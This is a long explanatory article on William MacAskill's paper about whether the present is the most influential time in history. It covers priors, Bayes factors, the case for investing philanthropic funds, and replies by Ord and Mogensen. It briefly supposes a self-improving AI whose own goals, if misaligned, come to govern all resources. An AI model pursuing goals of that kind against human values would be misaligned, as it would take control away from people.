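# William MacAskill's paper "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?"

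## What the paper claims and how it grew out of a forum post

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), the Oxford moral philosopher who did much to make future generations a subject for ethics. MacAskill had published an earlier version of the argument in 2019 as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

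The question matters to people who want to do good and do not mind when the good happens, because they can give money away now or invest it and give more later. Giving now looks right if the present offers opportunities that will not come again, but otherwise there is a good case for waiting. MacAskill concludes that the hinge claim, as he defines it, is "quite unlikely to be true", and that this can form part of an argument that impartial altruists should generally invest their resources. How much to save also depends on the return on savings and the risk of losing them.

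### Parfit's remarks and two views that could support them

Parfit made the claim at least three times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and gave this as the reason the part of moral theory about future generations matters most. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that if people act wisely in the next few, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

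He put it even more strongly in June 2015, in a talk at the Oxford Union for Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. By then he thought it fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, he said, the present may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humanity could found a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and humanity could also "blow it".

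MacAskill observes that Parfit simply asserts all this in his books while discussing other topics. The talk does contain one argument. Several things could end human history, the simplest being a very large asteroid, and settling other planets would guard against many of them, so the danger is greatest before people have spread out. MacAskill looks for fuller arguments and finds two worldviews that would make sense of the claim. Both are impartial, meaning that they weigh events without taking the standpoint of any particular person or period. Both are also longtermist, meaning that they make the very long-run future a major concern because most value probably lies there.

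On the Time of Perils view, extinction risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined planetary civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves and then either learning restraint or perishing. Humanity's time of perils began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon add to the danger. On this view, the period will end within a few centuries, when people either become wise enough to handle their technology safely or settle enough planets that no single disaster can kill everyone.

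The Time of Perils view supports the hinge claim only if today's altruists are unusually well placed to lower the risk. If the risk is high today but will be higher in 300 years, the later period may be more important. If the risk stays high for ever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, so preventing extinction now would be far less valuable. And if nobody can reduce the risk, donations would not help, however high it is.

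Adherents of the Value Lock-In view expect a coming technology to let the agents alive at the time fix their values for the rest of history. The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. They imagine that people build a machine that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the machine outstrips all of humanity combined. From then on, human preferences determine how every resource within reach is used if people have managed to align the machine with human values, and otherwise the machine's goals do. In the Forum post MacAskill also mentions a more general version, which he got from the researcher Carl Shulman. In this version the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives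 of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

### The case for investing

Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a longtermist who waits 200 years to give her money away would lose only a tiny fraction of the future she hopes to improve. Over that time, money invested at a real return of 5% a year would grow by a factor of about 17,000 (1.05^200). Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where MacAskill wrote it, describes this as one dollar becoming $17,000 at today's prices.

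Because the world will be richer too, MacAskill also measures the fund as a share of the world economy. He cites the economist Thomas Piketty for the claim that returns on investment exceed economic growth. If the gap is one percentage point, the fund's share grows about sevenfold over the same 200 years. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment.

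If a given sum buys the same influence however rich the rest of the world is, a dollar spent today must do about 17,000 times as much good as a dollar spent in two centuries before spending now is better. If influence depends on one's share of the world's resources, a given share need only do about seven times as much good now as then. Both figures ignore diminishing returns, and both are high thresholds. MacAskill does not choose between them, and the large gap deserves more attention than the chapter gives it.

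Both figures also assume that the fund survives and stays with people who share the donor's aims. Readers of the Forum post doubted this. MacAskill replied that a small donor could earn at least 2% a year and should put the yearly chance of losing the fund below that. One reader responded with the little data available on how often people abandon their values, which showed losses of 11% and 18% a year in two groups over five years. MacAskill thought that effective altruists could do better than the typical foundation if they wrote precise values into their foundation's constitution, chose successors very carefully and spread the money across countries.

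The chapter includes none of this exchange, which is directly relevant to the second of the two figures. A 1% chance of losing everything each year, compounded over 200 years, almost exactly cancels the sevenfold gain.

MacAskill advises waiting, but not forever. He explains in a note that the growth of knowledge, a large part of the reason to wait, will slow down, while each generation of delay leaves less future to affect. At some point the loss from waiting exceeds the gain. The case for investing today could also be overturned if the present is so exceptional that its opportunities outweigh all the growth given up by not investing, and MacAskill needs a way to measure that.

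### Influentialness

He calls the measure influentialness: how much expected good one can do at a given time by directly spending, rather than investing, a unit of resources. It has a place in a model by the economist Philip Trammell, who in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) studies how far philanthropists should spend on present projects and how far they should invest for later ones. In the basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the expected good done at a time depends on three things: the amount spent, the speed at which extra spending loses its effect, and a scale factor for the opportunities then available. Trammell uses the isoelastic function that is standard in economics. With it, spending an amount x at time t does good equal to

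s(t) × x^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

for any η other than 1. A larger η means that returns diminish faster. The scale factor s(t) is influentialness.

The model also includes a rate of pure time preference, δ, which covers the yearly risk that humanity dies out or that someone locks in the future. MacAskill therefore leaves that risk out of influentialness. Ben Snodin, in his notes on the paper, *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, finds this odd, given how little MacAskill otherwise uses the model. He has a point, since a donor deciding when to spend needs both quantities, and might have good reason to hurry in a century of ordinary influentialness if that risk were high enough.

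MacAskill makes one change to Trammell's model. He attaches the scale factor to a particular person at a particular time, because even if the present is influential, a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that make it so. The model can then address whom to give resources to as well as when.

MacAskill judges how influential people are by what they could do, whether or not they do it. He imagines someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will become and has the chance to talk him out of politics, but doesn't take it. MacAskill counts that person as highly influential even though they changed nothing.

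Influentialness also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer may have lived at a time when one act would shape the whole human future, but he had no way of knowing this, so he could not have turned resources into expected value. MacAskill calls such a moment "pivotal" but not influential. Later people could therefore be more influential than the present generation, even with worse opportunities, because they understand more. This definition strongly affects the comparison, because it makes every advance in scientific or moral knowledge count in favour of later people.

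The probabilities are those of the person deciding now, even when the comparison is with people who will live centuries from now and have better evidence. MacAskill explains this through the value of information. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing well, and that choosing well yields 1 unit of value and choosing badly yields nothing. Her expected result is 0.6. If new evidence would raise her chance to 80%, it is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 units to her, and she should give up any smaller amount to get it. The calculation is the same if a future person has the 80% chance instead. She should then pass her resources on to that person, even if a fifth of them would be lost on the way, because four-fifths of 0.8 is 0.64, which is still more than 0.6.

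The same reasoning applies when opportunities change over time. Suppose her best option today is worth 1, and a successor has an equal chance of an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5. The expected value of waiting is 1.25, so she should pass the money on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65 and she should spend the money herself. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to treat future people as machines for turning resources into good outcomes.

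Finally, influentialness covers only direct spending, not investment. If investment counted, earlier people would nearly always rank higher, since they could invest their money and pass on a larger sum to any later generation that was more influential. When MacAskill claims that people in the past were less influential than people today, he means that they could do less good by spending, which leaves open that they might have done a great deal by saving.

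### The two hypotheses

MacAskill's main hypothesis, which he calls HH, is that the whole of history will contain an astronomically large number of people, and that those alive today are "among the very most influential" of them all. He leaves "very most influential" vague, but suggests the million most influential people ever as one way to make it precise.

HH is a stronger claim than any Parfit made, because it concerns people alive today rather than the next few centuries. MacAskill narrows the claim deliberately, since a donor has reason to spend now only if the most influential time falls within her own lifetime. If it lies 100 or 1,000 years ahead, she has reason to save either way. He thinks Parfit would have accepted that we are among the most influential people ever if civilisation survives the next few centuries. Unless Parfit also thought survival very unlikely, he would then have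 had to give HH a probability above 10%. This is MacAskill's inference, and he says he is not attempting to interpret Parfit's text.

HH can seem too demanding because it compares the present with the distant past and far future, though a donor cannot send money into the past and can hardly count on sending it a million years ahead. MacAskill accepts this point and states a weaker claim, Restricted-HH, that we are among the very most influential people out of the very large number who will live over the next 1,000 years. That number might run from billions to hundreds of billions. He is cautious about the cut-off, though, because a fund that did last longer than 1,000 years might own a sizeable part of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of lasting that long could have great expected value.

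Restricted-HH is more useful than HH to someone deciding when to give. The Bostrom–Yudkowsky story requires HH, because in that story the coming transition is decisive for all of history. Strong evidence against HH could therefore leave the question of when to give fairly open.

### From Forum post to chapter

MacAskill published the Forum post on 3 September 2019. He was puzzled that longtermists he knew tended to give the hinge claim a probability above 10%, and many of them, he thought, above 30%, even though longtermism and the hinge claim are separate ideas. He wanted the post to make room for longtermists who expect past trends to continue and doubt that the present is special. He did not claim that its contents were original.

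The forum post hardly mentioned Parfit, although MacAskill had deliberately borrowed the phrase "hinge of history" from him. A reader, Pablo Stafforini, posted the passages from Parfit's books, and MacAskill replied that he had not known of the one from 1984. He was already planning to turn the post into a chapter for a volume in Parfit's honour.

The unit of comparison changed from centuries to people. The Forum post's hypothesis was that this is the most influential century. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a different prior (the probability one gives a claim before looking at the evidence) and said that one ought to count people or person-years. MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for this and proposed asking whether he was among the 100,000 most influential people ever. The chapter raised that number to a million.

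A mistake about the prior had a larger effect. MacAskill had supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected length of a million centuries. He therefore set the prior probability that this century is the most influential at one in a million, or one in 100,000 if the most influential century had to fall in the first tenth of history. He had divided one by the expected number of centuries, when he needed the expected value of one divided by the number of centuries. If civilisation is equally likely to last one century or 1,999, for example, the expected length is 1,000 centuries, and the post's method gives a prior of one in 1,000. But there is a 50% chance that this century is the only one, and so the most influential by default, which makes the correct prior just over a half.

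William Kiely made the objection in the comments, using a model in which each century has a 1% risk of extinction and civilisation lasts at most 1,000 centuries. In this model, the first century has a prior of about 4.65%. MacAskill replied, "I think I messed up this bit."

MacAskill repaired the prior in a March 2020 addition to the post by making it conditional. If civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior chance that this one is the most influential is 1/n. The chapter applies the same rule to people instead of centuries. He derives it from the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which a person should set their prior as if they were a random member of the population of each possible world. Under the conditional prior, being the most influential person in a short history is fairly likely, but it is not very interesting to a longtermist. MacAskill therefore changed the claim under test to the joint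 claim that the present is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead, which is why HH includes a clause about an astronomical number of people.

The paper leaves out some of the post, including a third argument that anyone who seems to live at the most influential time should suspect that they live in a computer simulation, because later people would want to simulate such times above all others. MacAskill was already reluctant to rely on this argument when he wrote the post. The paper also omits the post's list of other times that might be the most influential. The past candidates included the hunter-gatherer era, the Axial Age in which the major religions took shape, the writing of the American constitution and the Cold War. The future ones included a final world war, a world government and the first settlement of other solar systems. MacAskill had already conceded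 in the comments that the Axial Age did not fit his own definition, since founding a religion is closer to passing resources on than to spending them.

In the post, after weighing the arguments on both sides, MacAskill also put the probability of the hinge claim between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". Snodin regrets that the chapter gives no such figure for either HH or Restricted-HH. The omission matters because the practical advice became firmer in the meantime. In the post, MacAskill made no immediate claim about what to do, and thought that large sums might still go to the work that would be best if the hinge claim were true. In the comments, he favoured a mixture of near-term work and investment for later. In the chapter, he advises that impartial altruists should generally invest, but says only that HH is "quite unlikely".

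The paper added Restricted-HH, which is based on the point that only times a donor can reach matter to the donor's choice. MacAskill credits this point to Greg Lewis, another commenter. The paper also replaced the post's term "hingeyness", which was Trammell's word, after Shulman asked for something more elegant. In a straw poll MacAskill ran, "pivotality" came first with 17 of 65 votes and "influentialness" got seven. He still chose "influentialness", because he thought "hingeyness" sounded too unserious.

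The Global Priorities Institute issued the resulting paper in September 2020 as Working Paper 12-2020. Oxford University Press published it as a chapter of *Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit* in 2022, on pages 331 to 357. The chapter matches the working paper almost word for word, with the same 52 notes and only minor changes such as "humankind" for "mankind". An objection to one version therefore applies to the other, and the chapter's later date does not reflect further thought about the argument.

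## MacAskill's case that we are probably not at the hinge

MacAskill has two arguments against the hinge of history hypothesis (HH). The base rates argument is that any given person is extremely unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live, and that nobody has evidence strong enough to overcome this. The inductive argument is that people have grown more influential over time, so later people will probably be more influential than people today. Mogensen (2022), among others, criticizes both arguments in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*.

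### The prior

The base rates argument starts from the Self-Sampling Assumption, in a wording MacAskill takes from the philosopher Teruji Thomas. If a person's prior treats her as a random member of a population of n people, her prior probability of being among the m people with the most of some property F is m/n. For example, a Scot who knows nothing about how funny she is should put the chance that she is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to influence.

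He then needs a value for n. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even with only a billion people per century, that makes 10^16 people. If people also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total would be 10^24, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

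10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

This prior is one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. The argument does not depend on people settling other star systems. With only a hundred trillion (10^14) people to come, the prior is still one in 100 million, and MacAskill uses this higher figure in the rest of the argument.

The Self-Sampling Assumption is also a premise of the Doomsday Argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out soon, so MacAskill's argument may seem to be the same one reworded. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a simple example in which humanity is equally likely to die out early, after 100 billion people have lived, or to last until 100 quadrillion have. Someone learns that she is the 70 billionth person. By self-sampling, this was a million times more likely in the short history,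 so she should become almost certain that humanity will die out early. Some philosophers block this conclusion with the self-indication assumption, a more controversial rule on which one's existence favours worlds with more observers. This favours the long history by the same factor of a million, which restores the even odds.

MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, so he is not predicting that humanity will end early. Even someone who is sure of a vast future has to ask how likely she is to be among the most influential people in it.

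He also makes the point with a graph of the many ways influentialness might vary over the next million years. On the Value Lock-In view, the line is almost flat except for one spike at the present. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, he separates the claim that one short period settles most of how the future goes from the claim that this period is the present, and each needs its own support.

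### Why HH is "fishy"

A tiny prior does not guarantee a low posterior. Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up. The prior probability of that exact sequence was 1 in 52!, or about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees a random-looking sequence should be confident that those are the cards. If the cards instead come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, the onlooker should doubt that anyone shuffled the pack, even though a shuffle is equally likely to produce either sequence.

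MacAskill calls the second deal "fishy", meaning that some alternative hypothesis, not itself wildly improbable, would make the outcome reasonably likely. If the pack was not shuffled, the cards may well come out in order. No comparable hypothesis would make the random-seeming sequence reasonably likely.

The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Horwich's 1982 work on surprising events. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, explains it with a die that lands on five ten times running. He finds two different ideas in Horwich's account: a surprising event casts doubt on a background assumption (that the die is fair), and a rival hypothesis (that the die is loaded) would explain the event. The second can be true without the first, because a rival that explains an event very well may be so improbable that the background assumption remains credible. MacAskill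 therefore has to do more than show that a rival explanation exists.

In the case of HH, the background assumption is that one is reasoning well. MacAskill thinks that if a person seems to herself to be living at the hinge, then

P(reasoning poorly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning poorly)

is much greater than

P(reasoning correctly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning correctly).

MacAskill gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose someone who thinks the present is the hinge is 99% sure that she reasons well about such questions. Suppose also that good reasoning would make the present look like the hinge only if it were, and that poor reasoning would make it look so one time in a hundred. The probability that she reasons poorly and the present looks like the hinge is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The probability that she reasons well and it looks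 like the hinge is about 1 in 100 million. Error is therefore about 10,000 times more likely to be the explanation, even though she began almost certain that she reasons well.

MacAskill doubts that anyone's judgment on this question deserves 99% confidence. People have no good record of predicting which events will matter to history, and they have sometimes been badly wrong. One bias he names is salience: current events are vivid, while future technologies are unknown and people take past achievements for granted. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, also saw his own time as pivotal, and urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

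The other bias is confirmation bias, and MacAskill includes himself and Parfit among those prone to it. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk would be glad if others thought the risk was high, even if it is low, so they may overstate it without noticing. Once they have concluded that the risk deserves more attention, they also tend to collect arguments for that view. He concludes that the evidence for HH is "almost certainly a false positive".

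### How strong the evidence would have to be

MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would need to be to make HH a serious possibility. He measures its strength by the Bayes factor, which he defines in a note as P(hypothesis | evidence) / P(not-hypothesis | evidence). This is a slip, because that ratio is the posterior odds, which already include the prior. The Bayes factor is

P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not-hypothesis)

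and one multiplies the prior odds by it to get the posterior odds. The slip does no damage, since MacAskill uses the factor correctly in the calculation itself.

Going from a prior of 1 in 100 million (odds of 1 to 99,999,999) to a posterior of 1 in 10 (odds of 1 to 9) requires multiplying the odds by about 11 million. MacAskill divides the probabilities instead of the odds and gets 10 million, which is close enough.

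For comparison, MacAskill takes a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) calculate that such a result corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4 under reasonable assumptions, which they consider weak evidence. By convention, a factor of 100 is "decisive". HH would need a factor more than three million times as large as the trial's.

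The gap is smaller than it looks, because the factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would be enough, since 3^15 is about 14 million. But MacAskill describes the case for HH as a set of informal arguments about future events, which do not rest on data or well-understood mechanisms and mostly do not extrapolate trends. Few outside critics had examined them in depth when he wrote. He sees little reason to give them much more weight than one good trial.

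MacAskill does not go through the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* or Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which he says would take him too far from his topic. He instead makes a general claim about how much arguments of this kind could change anyone's mind, and readers who find those books unusually rigorous will be less convinced by it. He does allow that some evidence would be enough. He told Wiblin and Harris that someone who found herself president of the United States, with a finished artificial general intelligence ready for instructions, would have extremely strong evidence that her time was pivotal.

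### The inductive argument

The second argument is meant to count against HH whatever one's prior:

1. The influentialness of comparable people has increased over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have increased.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will probably continue to increase.
3. So the future people to whom altruists can pass resources will probably be more influential than altruists today.

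The second premise as printed lacks the words "to increase", so MacAskill seems to expect only that knowledge and opportunities will "continue into the future". In his summary, Riley Harris gives the intended meaning, which is that we should expect the trend to continue.

To test the first premise, MacAskill asks whether an altruist in the past should have spent her money or passed it on to the present. He thinks a well-educated European in 1600 should clearly have passed it on. She did not know that an asteroid or a supervolcano could threaten humanity, and could have done nothing about either. She believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Above all, she shared the morality of her time. She thought slavery was natural and women were inferior, and she lived among people who celebrated torture. Her charitable priorities would look very strange today.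 MacAskill allows one possible exception, which is spending to shape the values of the age, perhaps through religious institutions, because values can last a very long time.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear-cut, because people could have known about some of the risks from new technology. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had written about the dangers of AI. But there was little anyone could do about AI or engineered pathogens then, and scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Moral thought has advanced too. Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that differ in who exists and how many people exist, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone without it would reliably have put reducing existential risk ahead of other good works.

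In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill admitted that he had underestimated how much people could have known about AI and biological risks in the 1950s. He still thought that altruists of that decade should have passed their money on. They would probably have spent it on nuclear security, but Ord estimates that AI is about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. They might have done better to build a longtermist movement, but he counts that as investment. His main hesitation was that fighting fascism and Stalinism may have been an exceptional opportunity, because an ideology that survives until some event locks values in survives for good.

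MacAskill thinks the trend also holds for people who only want to help their own contemporaries, although one might expect the opposite because the world has grown richer and solved many of its easier problems. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s donors could, and eradicating smallpox turned out to be a superb use of money, but he doubts that a donor could have told it apart beforehand from all the aid projects that failed.

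For the second premise, MacAskill argues that later people will probably be better educated, have better tools for thinking, and know much more science. He lists some open questions they might answer: how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one, how to value a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, and how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. An answer to any of these could change what altruists ought to fund.

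Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and might make the greatest progress of all. MacAskill shares this hope and points out that it fits badly with the hinge claim. If later generations discover that people today are badly mistaken about morality, they will be able to spend the money better, and some of today's best-intended work may turn out to be harmful.

The inductive argument is the more useful of the two for a donor, because it concerns the people she could pass her money to and doesn't depend on how many people the future contains.

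### What MacAskill grants to the other side

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in ways that should raise the probability of HH a good deal. If humanity spreads to the stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation of many planets. Everyone today lives on one planet, so a single disaster could kill them all. Civilisation is also still small, so any given sum of money is a larger share of its total resources. And one person can reach almost anyone else at once, whereas a message to the nearest other solar system would take four years.

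He thinks the smallness of present civilisation is the most important of these points. The danger of having only one planet is easier to overstate. The yearly risk of a collision with a large asteroid is about one in 100 million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, but he attributes almost two-thirds of it to misaligned superintelligence, and a second planet would give little protection against that. The period in which one group can easily influence everyone may also last a long time. People may remain mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and then mostly within the solar system, where messages take only hours.

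MacAskill thinks the best argument that we are at the hinge is the one from growth. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, and this cannot last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years it would be about 10^86 times its present size, or 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So we live in a brief period of very fast growth, when people run through possible technologies quickly and are more likely to find one that decides the future. In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, a conference session with Habiba Islam, he said that this argument had moved him a little since the Forum post, partly because he had come to take seriously the idea that growth might speed up to 5% or 10% a year.

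MacAskill argues, however, that the rapid change brought by fast growth takes away much of longtermists' advantage. They should do especially well in a stable world, where they can plan far ahead and few others compete for projects whose benefits come late.

These concessions are larger than the comparison with a single trial might suggest. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that facts of this kind had raised his credence to the 0.1% to 1% he gave in the Forum post. He said it hardly mattered whether the prior was one in a million or one in a trillion, because with a lower prior the fact of living so early would count for correspondingly more. He is willing to make a very large update on the observation that people today live early, on one planet and in a small population, but not a similar one on an informal story about what will happen in the next few decades.

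But all of these facts will probably remain true for centuries, and some for millennia, so none of them singles out the present. MacAskill reasons that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling in the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that 10% gives this century a 0.1% chance. He therefore concludes that the most influential people may well live "within the next few thousand years". The growth of knowledge makes the later part of that period more likely.

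### Two weaker claims

Someone might give up HH and claim only that the present is enormously influential, which may seem enough for a donor. MacAskill has two replies. First, the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story requires HH, so anyone who cannot accept HH must also reject that story, and this may change what she works on. Second, if some later time is even more influential, a longtermist has the obvious alternative of saving her money for that time instead of spending it now.

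Restricted-HH, which covers only the next 1,000 years, is harder to rebut. MacAskill still thinks the wider comparison is useful, partly because we can learn from the past what makes a time influential. If the period when the world religions were founded was influential, periods when new ideologies emerge may be too.

He makes a similar case against Restricted-HH but gives no numbers. By his method, if 100 billion people will live over the next 1,000 years, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, and a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 1 in 10. That is still a large update to base on informal arguments, but the factor is a thousandth of what HH requires.

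The base rates argument is therefore much weaker against Restricted-HH, and MacAskill relies more on the shortage of evidence. The features that make this millennium special compared with the distant future do little to distinguish today from the year 2300. He said in *Q&A with Will MacAskill* that he wished he had emphasized this more. A donor wants to know how influential this year is compared with a decade or a century from now, and it is much harder to argue that this year stands out than that this century does. The inductive argument still applies in full to Restricted-HH.

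### Longtermism without the hinge

MacAskill ends the paper by saying that there are good reasons to think the present is unusually influential. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was not arguing that existential risk is low, since a high risk today would not by itself make HH true.

He also agreed in the interview that one can have reason to act on HH without thinking it likely. A donor who gives HH a 1% chance should ask how confident in it she, or whoever inherits her money, could expect to be in 20 or 50 years. If nobody will ever get far above 1%, waiting for certainty means never spending the money. He thought this could justify spending some of it now, but not a "monomaniacal" focus on the present, since people in 50 or 100 years may well give the same 1% chance to their own time.

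A low credence in HH is also compatible with longtermism. Someone who finds HH very unlikely can still believe that the effects of her actions on the very long run matter most, a position MacAskill called "outside-view longtermism" in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* In fact, the case for investing depends on there being a long future.

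## Objections from Ord, Shulman and Mogensen

In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord agreed that nobody has evidence strong enough to overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's. But he disputed the prior itself, which he thought the argument mostly depended on.

### Ord's declining prior

MacAskill's rule treats everyone in a history of a given length alike. Ord thinks earlier times deserve more weight, because an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one. If each century carries a 10% risk of such an event, the chance that it comes in the first century is 10%, in the second 9% (0.9 × 0.1), and in the third about 8%, and it keeps falling after that. If the risk is constant but unknown, the chance still falls, though more slowly.

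For an unknown risk, Ord turns to Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every level of risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely. On that assumption, the probability of getting through n centuries without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of getting through n + 1 centuries is 1/(n + 2). Once n centuries have passed quietly, the chance that the event comes in the next one is therefore

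1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to risks close to 0 or 1. This prior changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2) and the chance to about 1 in 4,000.

He then argues for counting lives instead of centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history so far. The chance of a pivotal event then rises to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. A Bayes factor of about 2 would raise 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, and MacAskill himself puts the Bayes factor from one good trial at 3.

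MacAskill replied that Ord was estimating a different probability. Laplace's rule gives the chance that an event happens for the first time, whereas MacAskill wants the chance that someone is the most influential person ever. Another reader compared the first year in which anyone was called Steve with the year that had the most Steves. One can expect firsts to cluster early in history without expecting peaks to do the same.

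MacAskill illustrated the problem with a history of only three people. Laplace's rule gives the first person a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. The missing quarter is the chance that the event never happens while they are alive, which makes sense for a lock-in but not for a superlative such as "most influential". Similarly, the first person ever to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she expected billions of successors.

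MacAskill also objected that the result depends on when one starts counting, which could be the industrial revolution, the origin of the species or the first mammals. The rule is also inconsistent, because it gives the same probability to a lock-in of any values, a lock-in of Kantian values and a lock-in of fascist values. In a long note to the chapter, he repeats most of these points and calls the proposal "a red herring". If early people tend to be more influential, he wants to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than build them into the prior.

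Ord answered several of these objections. He argued that the starting date matters little if one counts lives, because early populations were so small. He would use the rule only where the length of history is unknown or where one occurrence prevents another, and not for strength or beauty. For narrower events, such as a lock-in of Kantian values, he would first estimate how long it would take for the event to have an even chance of happening, then adjust the rule to fit.

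Ord was more troubled by the objection that his prior implies the pivotal event has probably already happened. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 2,000 centuries passing without such an event is only 1 in 2,001. Ord conceded that this was a problem for his prior and not for MacAskill's. The problem is less serious if one counts lives instead of centuries, because the chance of getting through 20 periods of equal population without the event is 1 in 21, or about 1 in 8 with the Jeffreys prior.

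But it also weakens Ord's fallback argument that anyone unsure which prior to use should give his some weight, and would then get a substantial probability. A reply in the thread pointed out that so many centuries without the event should shift weight towards priors on which it is rare. Ord agreed that this might remove the effect of mixing the priors.

Ord had described the 1/(n + 2) rule as an illustration. His main claim was only that the prior should decline over time, and MacAskill agreed that early people are more likely to be influential. They still disagreed about how steeply the prior should decline. Ord thought that if this was the disagreement, neither of them could settle it from priors alone.

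This weaker claim is correct. The chapter compares the evidence for HH with a prior of one in 100 million before allowing for how early we live, which makes the evidence look more inadequate than MacAskill himself believes it is. The figure of 1 in 20 is harder to defend. At best it is the chance of a pivotal event, which altruists might be unable to affect.

Ord's prior also makes a long future improbable. He noted that it matches Richard Gott's version of the Doomsday Argument, under which there is an x% chance that we are among the first x% of people. If 100 billion people have lived so far, the chance that at least 100 trillion are still to come is about 1 in 1,000. A commenter objected that the prior therefore still makes high influence over a long future very unlikely.

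Ord replied that a future ten times as large is a tenth as likely but contains ten times as many people. Each tenfold step therefore adds the same amount to the expected population, so the total grows without limit and preventing extinction keeps its enormous value. He admitted that this result may be brittle, because any firm upper limit on the number of people would make the total finite.

### Mogensen on what the hinge claim means

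In a 2023 reply to MacAskill in *Analysis*, Mogensen points out that HH, as worded, includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we knew HH to be true, Mogensen observes, "zero urgency would attach to lowering the risk of extinction this century", because humanity would be certain to survive.

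He suggests a repair. The claim should require only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction. This changes the prior a great deal. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions, counting those alive now. If N equals n, self-sampling gives a probability of 1/n that one is among the million most influential of them. Since nobody knows N, one has to average over its possible values:

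P(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

Using 1/E(N) instead would repeat the mistake that Kiely caught in the Forum post, because a few enormous values of n dominate E(N), while the small values dominate E(1/N).

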